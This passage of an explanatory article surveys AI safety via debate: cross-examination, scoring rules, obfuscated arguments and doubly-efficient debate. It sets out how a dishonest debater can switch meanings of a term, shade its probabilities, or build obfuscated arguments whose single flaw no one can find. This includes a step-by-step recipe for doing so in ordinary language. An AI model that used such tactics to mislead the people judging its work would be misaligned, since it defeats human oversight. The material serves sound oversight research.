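Splitting arguments into short claims also made it easier for a dishonest debater to switch between meanings of an ambiguous term. Suppose Alice argues that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone, more of which is now under water. If Bob denies that the water spills over, she says she meant the ice and air together, since an increase in their combined displacement would raise the water. Neither meaning makes both steps correct, but a judge who sees only one step will not notice the switch.

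Judges can't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when limited to 250 characters. Bob can ask Alice what she means, but if the argument contains many vague terms, there isn't room to clarify them all.

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. The solution came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about what has happened since, and quote its answer to the judge.

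In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air. The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says the ice alone, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the ice and air, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Alice could answer at random, but Bob may ask about ten copies the same question and show the judge two conflicting answers. She could also answer evasively. Barnes and colleagues hoped that Bob could then rephrase the question and quote her evasions against her, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

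*Writeup* also applies the rule to a prime-counting debate. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, that part is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7. Once a copy of Alice has said which she means, Bob knows which part of her argument to attack.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human trials needed substitutes. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and replay the debate from there. In another, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the original statement and answered questions about it, which encouraged debaters to leave clear notes about what they meant. For AI debaters, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google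 DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a simpler rule, in which Bob points to one faulty gate.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also expands the class of problems that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. It resembles NP, except that the proofs can be exponentially long. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that it is larger.

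The three-colour problem can also be posed for a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points. A short program describes the network by reporting whether any two given points are connected. Alice claims that three colours are enough, but she could never write the colouring out.

Bob names two connected points. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first point and another copy for the colour of the second, using copies saved before Bob chose. An Alice who knew both points could name two different colours, but neither copy knows what the other has been asked. Consistent answers therefore describe one fixed colouring of the entire network. If a valid colouring exists, Alice can answer from it and will always be right. If none exists, her colouring must give some connected pair the same colour, and Bob names that pair. If she answers at random, Bob can show that copies give different colours for the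 same point.

Barnes and colleagues explain the gain by returning to the midpoint game, which works only if Alice can state the computer's entire memory in a short message. If the memory is too large for that, she can only describe it vaguely. After a couple of rounds, her descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may each fit exponentially many exact states, leaving Bob unable to find the faulty half with any feasible number of questions. Cross-examination lets him ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of memory at any moment. The copies' most common answers determine a complete history of the computation, and if Alice's final result is wrong, that history must contain a wrong step. Bob keeps challenging the half that contains it until only one step remains. The judge can see the error if Alice describes that step as her copies did, and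 if she changes a bit, Bob can quote the copies' conflicting answers.

Bob can do this only if he knows how Alice's copies would answer exponentially many questions. The stated justification for this assumption is that the debaters are copies of the same model, with access to each other's internal activations. Even so, the pair of points Bob should name depends on Alice's colouring, so this is closer to a Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as leader than to dominance.

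A Nash equilibrium may not exist. *Writeup* gives the example of two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. A team that always plays rock is predictable and loses to paper. Randomising would normally solve this, as it does in matching pennies, but teammates who randomise separately will often choose different moves, and they can't agree on a move without the other team knowing. A dishonest debater under cross-examination also wants to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent. The authors thought that the game had no equilibria and that training might therefore be unstable.

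*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) explains what results of this kind mean. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if a polynomial-time human judge has some strategy under which every optimal model correctly answers every problem in the class. The judge need not be able to verify the answers. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally if doing so means solving problems outside P. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as it is useful to know that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited resources.

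### Looping: payments to recurse

The recursive rules must specify who chooses the subject of the next round. If the system picks a debater at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same pointless question, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can assess. Barnes considered a forced draw as bad as a dishonest win, because a method that usually ends in draws is useless.

Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which part of the argument to examine next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends, and if both are, the system picks one of them at random. Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and earns 100 for exposing a lie. An honest debater who needs 20 choices to reach the lie still gains 80 points. A dishonest debater who steers through a correct argument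 loses a point with every choice and finds no lie to expose.

### Stated probabilities: proper scoring rules

Debaters often have to say how likely something is. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the claim turns out to be true, the higher figure looks better, so a judge who simply picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater 98 per cent of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible will therefore teach them to overstate their certainty.

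The remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the highest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A standard example scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The table shows the result using natural logarithms.

| Outcome | Chance | Winner if only wins count | Overclaimer's lead under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
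| Claim is true | 98% | Overclaimer | +0.020 |
| Claim is false | 2% | Honest debater | −5.298 |
| Average | | Overclaimer, 98% of the time | −0.086 |

The overclaimer still wins 98 debates out of 100, but loses far more in the other two than it gains in the rest. Debaters must therefore train to maximise their average score rather than their number of wins. The game remains zero-sum if each debater's payoff is its score minus its opponent's.

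### Dependent answers: conditioning

Scoring each answer separately causes problems when the answers depend on one another. Suppose Alice argues that A and B are both true and that together they prove her conclusion. Bob has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, so he concludes that A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which one is wrong. If he gives each a probability of 50 per cent, he seems to allow a 25 per cent chance that both are true, as if they were independent coin tosses.

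Under the conditioning rule, both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to the earlier ones were correct. Bob can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is. His answers now imply that Alice's argument fails, even though he can't say where.

In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes and judge only the final round. By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that none of their rules could stop obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find.

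## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find the flaw with reasonable effort. The OpenAI team encountered such arguments in its trials with human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate may take too much computation to find. The trials suggested a more serious problem, that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, while appearing to play honestly.

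### The definition and the honest argument that looks the same

Suppose Alice defends an answer that both she and Bob know is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call her argument obfuscated if a small number of flawed steps make it invalid, it is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to find one of those steps, and neither debater knows where the flawed steps are. Bob can honestly say no more about any particular step than that it has a small chance of being wrong.

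Now suppose that Alice's answer is correct, and both debaters know it. Her argument is again very long, and a few errors anywhere in it would invalidate it. Bob, now the dishonest debater, says that it contains errors but that he can't tell where.

The judge hears nearly the same debate in both cases. In an argument with 1,000 steps, Alice might say each step is 99.99 per cent likely to be correct, which gives the whole argument about a 90 per cent chance of being sound if errors are independent. Bob might put each step at 99.9 per cent, which gives it about a 37 per cent chance. To decide between them, the judge would have to notice a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in how reliable a single step is. Inspecting a step hardly helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

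The judge could still tell the two cases apart by considering how likely Bob was to find a flaw. If he would probably have found one had it existed, his failure to produce it is evidence for Alice. The problem therefore arises only when an honest Alice cannot convince the judge that Bob would probably have found a flaw. This may be untrue of her argument, or she may not know whether it is true. She may also know it from long experience with similar arguments, which she cannot pass on to the judge in a debate.

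### Hiding a factor of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Fast tests can show that a number of this size is not prime without revealing its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

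1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob has run a test and knows that at least one claim is false, but he is supposed not to know which.

Taken literally, the example doesn't quite work, because one of the two factors is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. Wherever Alice places X, Bob can name a claim that must be false. She can prevent this by discussing only possible factors up to the square root, which is enough to settle the question. Exactly one of her two claims is then false, and she chooses X so that each is equally likely to be the false one.

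From here the debate runs like the one about counting primes, until a single number remains, which the judge can test by division. The square root of RSA-2048 is about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸, so getting there takes about 1,024 splits. If Bob always knew which half to challenge, he would arrive at a factor after 1,024 choices, so playing this debate well is at least as hard as factoring the number. If he guesses, his chance of arriving at the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so the debate will almost always end at a number that does not divide RSA-2048, as Alice said.

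In the matching honest debate, Alice says that RSA-2048 does have factors. Her evidence is the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The proof first proves a lemma, then shows that the lemma implies the test never labels a prime as composite. Bob replies that one of these two steps is wrong but that he can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano offered this pair as a simple illustration and did not think it would itself defeat debate. The reliability proof is fairly short, so Alice might persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They added that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

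Factoring has advanced since 2020. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the subject, RSA-2048 was still unbroken on 1 December 2026. The record is RSA-896, a 270-digit number. Weis (2026) published its two factors in *RSA-896* after finding them with the AI model Claude on 19 September. The computation used a faster implementation of a known method and took the equivalent of about 30 years on one graphics processor. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms, so the announcement does not show whether factoring has become easier.

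Alice's tactic does not depend on the answer. She needs only a problem where both debaters can tell that a flaw exists but neither can find it. Before September 2026 she could have used RSA-896. Today Bob can look up its smaller factor and challenge whichever half contains it, so she would have to choose a larger number or a different problem.

### One false leaf among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim *F*. It uses the symbol ⇒ for "implies", where *P* ⇒ *Q* is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false.

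Alice picks a proposition *A* that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50 per cent likely. She then claims *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Together these claims imply *F*. Since *F* is false, one of them must be false, but which one depends on whether *A* is true.

Next she defends each of these claims by splitting it again, using two more unsettled propositions, *B* and *C*. Her argument now rests on four claims, the leaves of the tree:

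- *B* ⇒ *A*
- (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

The first pair together imply *A*, and the second pair together imply *A* ⇒ *F*. The table shows which leaf is false in each case.

| *A* | *B* | *C* | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| True | Either | False | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| False | True | Either | *B* ⇒ *A* |
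| False | False | Either | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |

If the three propositions are independent, each leaf has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one.

The second round of splitting follows a rule that Alice can repeat indefinitely. To defend a claim *P*, she picks an unsettled *Q* and asserts *Q* ⇒ *P* and (*Q* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P*. If *P* is true, both are true whatever *Q* is. If *P* is false, exactly one is false, the first if *Q* is true and the second if *Q* is false. True claims therefore split only into true ones, and the single flaw passes to one leaf at each stage.

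After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, of which one is false. A judge who inspects one leaf at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing the flaw. Bob does no better by challenging one branch at each stage, since he has to guess correctly ten times in a row. Inspecting 100 different leaves would reveal the flaw about 10 per cent of the time, and a 50 per cent chance would require inspecting 512. Ten more rounds would produce more than a million leaves. Alice needs one unsettled proposition for each split, so 1,023 for the tree with 1,024 leaves. Bob would have to settle only the ten on the path to the false leaf, but he can't settle any.

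This nearly removes the reward for honesty. If each debate ends with the inspection of one leaf, a dishonest Alice wins 1,023 times out of 1,024, while an honest Alice wins every time. These win rates assume a perfect judge. A judge who misjudged one leaf in a hundred would make about ten mistakes for every flawed leaf.

### A recipe for ordinary language

A judge might become suspicious if a debate about icebergs turned to unrelated propositions that nobody can settle, so Barnes and Christiano describe a more natural procedure. Alice starts with the answer she must defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it helps her support her answer even if it is false. She then argues that the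 subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and defends those claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, she has either ended up defending a true claim or collected many relevant false claims that the debate allows her to assume. Those false claims make it easy to support a false conclusion. She never needs to know which of her subclaims are false, so she does not have to be more capable than Bob.

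The team wrote out argument trees of this kind for several of its physics puzzles, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each box in a tree contains a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The boxes beneath it contain subquestions whose dishonest answers should together imply the dishonest answer above. The flaw can be a dishonest answer that doesn't follow from those beneath it, or one that is plainly worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw without looking at every box, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

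The team compared these with trees for honest arguments, which were also unwieldy. One already had about 30 boxes with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement over any leaf was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which the team thought was probably too much to ask. In an honest tree about icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if the debate ended at one particular box. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

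Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can share both. First, obfuscated arguments do not reflect how the debater came to believe the answer. An honest physicist who reached an answer by intuition must also construct a different argument for a lay judge, either by justifying the intuition or by doing without it. Second, obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, which was also true of the honest trees.

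The evidence from these trees is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. The team wrote some such arguments and judged that a debater could become good at it with practice. In mechanics, Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument looked suspicious, because arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the trials more weight, and think obfuscation is a likely end point of debate in some settings because it emerged naturally in them.

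### Which assumption fails

Theorem 1 and the extension of debate to NEXP both assume unlimited computing power, and this assumption fails. The proofs are valid, but they do not apply if Bob has to stop computing at some point.

Barnes and Christiano explain that they had hoped for debaters that, without having unlimited power, had learned compact ways of thinking about a problem that would take exponentially many steps to spell out in terms a person could follow. The debaters would then unpack only the parts in dispute, and the judge could trust the rest without seeing it. With obfuscated arguments, however, a debater can have compact knowledge of the answer and still be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's long argument. For example, Bob can know that RSA-2048 is composite and still have no idea where Alice's argument goes wrong.

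A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives an example of how much work obfuscated arguments can add. Suppose the debaters can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each a shortcut that takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing out the full justification would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and she expands only that one, for a total of about 2,000. But some of the steps may be questions to which neither debater knows the answer. If Alice has answered exactly one of them wrongly and nobody knows which, Bob has to check all 1,000 expansions, which again takes a million steps.

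Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only claims that somebody could verify with the debaters' own computing resources. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. MA contains the yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof in which the prover, Merlin, sends a single written message and the verifier, Arthur, checks it, tossing coins if he wishes. The usual completeness and soundness requirements apply. MA is a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. PSPACE contains all of MA, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

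The class is MA because a polynomial-time debater can only write out an argument of polynomial length, and a checker can go through all of it without help. A longer argument exists only implicitly, and the judge would have to rely on Bob to find its flaws. Barnes and Christiano present the conclusion as an analogy, not a theorem. MA is also an upper limit, since Merlin's unlimited power lets him find proofs that a real debater might miss.

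A large argument can still be trusted in two cases. The first is when it is small enough, relative to the computation available in training, for random challenges to find even a single flaw. The second is when it is robust, meaning that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are. A flaw is much easier to find when there are many. In a tree of 1,024 leaves, a judge has to inspect 922 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a false leaf if there is only one, but 23 if there are 100.

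Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions fit neither description. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not write down, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who says that analysing a physics problem through energy usually works better than adding up forces, because it worked better in training. The debater could in principle state how well the method did on each half of the training examples and let the opponent challenge either figure, but in practice neither debater will remember results for individual examples.

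Debate could still be a way to check arguments too large for one person to read, but these doubts removed the reason for thinking that the size of the argument hardly matters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way debate may fail to reproduce the verdict of a much longer process of human judgement. Expanding the whole debate would expose the flaw, but the debaters lack the resources to do that. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to avoid the problem.

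### Objections and replies

Readers of the 2020 post suggested several solutions, including having Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument has the suspicious structure of an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that Bob could win. An expert who has solved many physics problems may well sense that an approach will get messy, but be unable to give any better reason than that feeling. The judge lacks this experience, and Alice's argument only has to look normal to the judge for her to succeed.

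*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tries to give Bob a test he can use instead of relying on a feeling. Suppose Alice claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in any of a long list of ranges. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says there is no factor where Bob put one, he has shown that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have.

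This test needs problems that Bob secretly knows the answer to and that Alice cannot distinguish from those in the real debate, and such problems are not always available. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to its input. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives one fixed output, Bob can't prepare a solved example without solving the puzzle himself, but if the output may vary, he can pick an input first and easily compute the output. A reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if the two problems were known to be about equally difficult, a condition that nobody had found a useful way to make precise.

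Giving Bob more computing power than Alice helps in milder cases. If the question is which of many options is best, Alice can offer the best one she has found so far, knowing that a longer search might turn up a better one. With more computing power, Bob can carry out that search. The judge could also check whether the verdict changes when Alice gets the extra computing power instead. But a moderate increase doesn't help with a number like RSA-2048, because Bob either finds a factor or learns almost nothing about where it is.

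Another reader suggested that each debater write out a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge can understand, and then quote short passages from the other's text, where an honest debater would always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes and Christiano replied that this does work and was close to how they imagined people would run debate in practice. But the debaters must be able to write down the entire argument, which brings the method back to MA. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later built doubly-efficient debate on the same idea.

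Other experts might have found the flaws in the physics trees. One reader observed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over all the steps, just as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts and whether physics was a special case. Barnes and Christiano had not tested this systematically and said they would welcome such experiments. They warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because AI systems might become good at a strategy that does not come naturally to people. The trees therefore show only that one group of capable people could not easily find certain flaws, not that nobody could.

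### The same problem in iterated amplification

Christiano had also developed iterated amplification, a method of training AI systems without debate. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into subquestions and passing these to an AI model. For the vacation question, the subquestions might cover climate and the price of flights. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the person uses the new model to answer harder questions. As Barnes explained to Filan, each repetition produces a model that imitates a larger tree of questions and subquestions.

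In amplification, the danger comes from dividing a question into subquestions, some of which the model does not know how to answer. If someone split the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime into questions about whether it has a factor in each of several ranges, a model that found no factors would give a plausible "no" every time, and the combined answer would be wrong. Barnes and Christiano say that people cannot always tell such a tree of subquestions from one that divides the question well and reaches a correct answer unless they unpack the whole tree. Amplification has no opposing debater, so changing the rules for how Bob chooses which claim to challenge would not help.

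## Doubly-efficient debate: honest play at affordable cost

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and people check only one step. It avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument, so that Bob has enough computation to check every line. The name "doubly-efficient" comes from earlier work on interactive proofs and means that both the honest debater and the judge must work within limited time.

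Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws he drafted and others voted for. To train a system on this task directly, expert lawyers would have to read every draft in full. The researchers wanted a person to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

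### What the definition requires

A debate protocol in their sense consists of three programs: an honest strategy for Alice, an honest strategy for Bob, and a procedure for the judge. All three can query the human-judgement oracle. Three quantities describe the cost:

- *P*, the running time of the two honest strategies
- *V*, the running time of the judge
- *q*, the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle, and so to real people

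Completeness means an honest Alice defending a correct answer wins with probability at least *c* > 1/2. Soundness means a dishonest Alice beats an honest Bob with probability at most *s* < 1/2. The time limit *P* applies only to the honest strategies, so an honest player's opponent may have unlimited computing power.

A protocol could satisfy Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper even if the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system can do. The new definition rules out such protocols, but it also covers fewer problems. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, honest play takes slightly more than *T* steps, so it is practical only when solving the problem directly is practical, which is not the case for every problem in PSPACE.

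The table lists the computing resources that the three main protocols need, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.1: halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | At most one | Always |
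| Theorem 5.3: full transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | At most one | Always |
| Theorem 6.2: varying judgements | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² | At least 3/5 of the time |

The factor log *T* is small. For a computation of a million steps, it is about 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep running debates after training, without human judges. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

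### Halving the computation

Theorem 5.1 uses the midpoint game, in which Bob keeps choosing the half he disputes until one step remains. The judge checks that step, asking a person one question if it requires human judgement.

The proof also bounds the work each side must do. An honest Alice runs the *T*-step computation once and reads the midpoints off her record. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round. The stretches halve in length, so he performs at most *T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + … steps, which is less than 2*T*. For a computation of about a million steps, the debate lasts 20 rounds and Bob performs at most about two million steps. For the 2¹⁰⁰-step computation in the original midpoint game, he would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

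The judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses, because every midpoint is a complete copy of that memory. If the computer has a 100-page contract in memory, each of the 20 midpoints includes all 100 pages. Reading them is still much less work than checking a million steps, but the goal is for the judge to read only a few sentences.

### Pointing at one step in a full transcript

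Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory with a simpler protocol:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the entire computation, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the computation asks for human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks whether the step follows from them, asking a person if necessary. If it does, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

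If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step in her transcript does not follow from the lines before it. Bob can find such a step by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where her transcript differs from his. If her transcript is correct, there is no faulty step for him to find. Whoever defends the correct answer therefore always wins by being honest, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for that side.

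The theorem relies on cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Its main use here is to let the judge consult only selected parts of a transcript.

An obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage in this game. Bob may not know where her error is when the debate begins, but he can find it by checking every line, which takes about as much computation as solving the problem did. Alice cannot use the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, since a full transcript would have to cover about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

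The theorem requires the debaters to predict human judgement perfectly. Suppose an honest Alice predicts each answer correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and her transcript contains 10,000 predictions. On average ten will be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000. Bob can win by pointing to any one mistake, even if it doesn't affect the final answer.

### When people disagree

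People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that returns the judgement of a randomly chosen person, so the probability of a yes depends on the question. Debaters must therefore predict that probability instead of a single answer.

Their example is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan:

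1. Search the literature for studies on the subject.
2. Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and drop any study with clear methodological flaws.
3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

The plan is the program, and Alice carries it out. Most of the steps are mechanical, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice says that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob accepts this figure, the debate still needs a yes-or-no answer before it can continue, because later steps depend on whether the study is included.

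If Alice chose the answers, she could always pick the ones that suited her. The 2018 paper left this problem open. Theorem 6.2 solves it for computations that Alice can write out in full, by having the debaters generate a random number together. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each name a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. If the result is at most Alice's stated probability, the answer is yes. In the example, 0.33 is below Alice's 0.75, so the answer is that the study has a clear flaw, and Alice leaves it out. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can rig it alone.

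Bob may stop the debate after any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. If the two are close enough, Alice wins; otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the final line of the transcript determines the winner, and nobody has to consult a human.

### The Lipschitz condition

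The judge can only estimate a probability from a sample, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in her favour. Whether these shifts affect the result depends on the computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising the answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions, by their average or by whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Suppose there are 1,000 questions to which everybody would answer no. If Alice raises the probability of a yes on each question from 0 to 1/600, the expected share of yes answers rises by only 1/600. But the number of yes answers will be odd about 48 per cent of the time, when it should always be even.

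The theorem therefore covers only *K*-Lipschitz computations. In these, if the oracle's probability of answering yes changes by at most a small amount on every question, the probability that the whole computation outputs yes changes by less than *K* times that amount. *K* is about 1 for a procedure that picks one question at random from a list and returns the oracle's answer, and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even procedure.

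*K* also depends on how close people's answers are to the point where the result changes. For example, a procedure might ask 10,000 questions and report the majority answer. If each question has a 75 per cent chance of a yes, the probabilities would have to fall by about 25 percentage points to overturn the result, and *K* is about 4. If the chance is only 50.5 per cent, a fall of one point will usually overturn it, and *K* is about 70.

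For any computation of *T* steps, *K* is at most proportional to *T*. But the number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. For the vote on 10,000 questions, that square root is 100, so the protocol saves human work if *K* is 4 but saves almost none if *K* is 70.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that computations with a large *K* are hardly worth doing. Any real estimate of what people think will contain small errors, and if those errors can reverse the result, the result means little even with unlimited human labour. This argument is convincing for the odd-or-even question but less so for close votes, where people care about the outcome.

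### What "constant" means in numbers

For a fixed *K*, the number of human judgements in Theorem 6.2 does not depend on the length of the computation. The paper calls this number constant and gives the formulas for it. The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the judge asks 192 × *d*² × ln 100 people, where ln is the natural logarithm.

With *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 answers, or about 19.9 million. At one minute per answer, checking one step of one debate would take about 166 years of full-time work. With *K* = 4, as in the clearer of the two votes, the judge needs about 318 million answers, although the procedure contains only 10,000 judgements. Under these constants, even with *K* = 1, the protocol needs less human work than doing the computation once by hand only if the computation contains more than about 20 million judgements.

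The protocol needs millions of answers because it has to catch Alice even if her probabilities are off by only a fraction of a percentage point at every step. With *K* = 1, the judge rules against her if her probability differs from the sample by 1/600 or more. In the caffeine example, she keeps her win only if between 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of people find a clear flaw. A few dozen answers would be enough to expose a larger lie, such as saying 75 per cent when the truth was 30.

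Bob has to be more lenient than the judge. He stops the debate only if Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by 1/300 or more, because he loses if he challenges her and the judge's sample then agrees with her. Alice can therefore shade her figures slightly without Bob or the judge catching it, but the Lipschitz condition ensures that this changes the probability of the final answer by less than 1/150.

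The debaters also need samples, which they get by predicting human answers. For a computation of 1,000 steps with *K* = 1, the honest strategy draws about 50 million predictions per step, or 50 billion in all. These take computing time but no human labour.

Much of this number comes from a loose bound in the proof. The paper uses a simple form of the Chernoff bound, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard formula, gives the same guarantee with a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. The growth with *K*² is harder to avoid, because measuring a probability twice as precisely takes four times as many answers.

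The honest side's guaranteed win rate is 3/5, partly because the computation needs to be right only 2/3 of the time. The rest of the loss comes from sampling errors and from shading, which means slightly misstating probabilities. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable, but getting from 60 to 99 per cent takes about 130 repetitions. The guarantee also does not make honesty a dominant strategy. A debater defending the correct answer might win slightly more often by shading its probabilities, so the theorem does not show that every statement at equilibrium is honest.

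### The computer-checked proof

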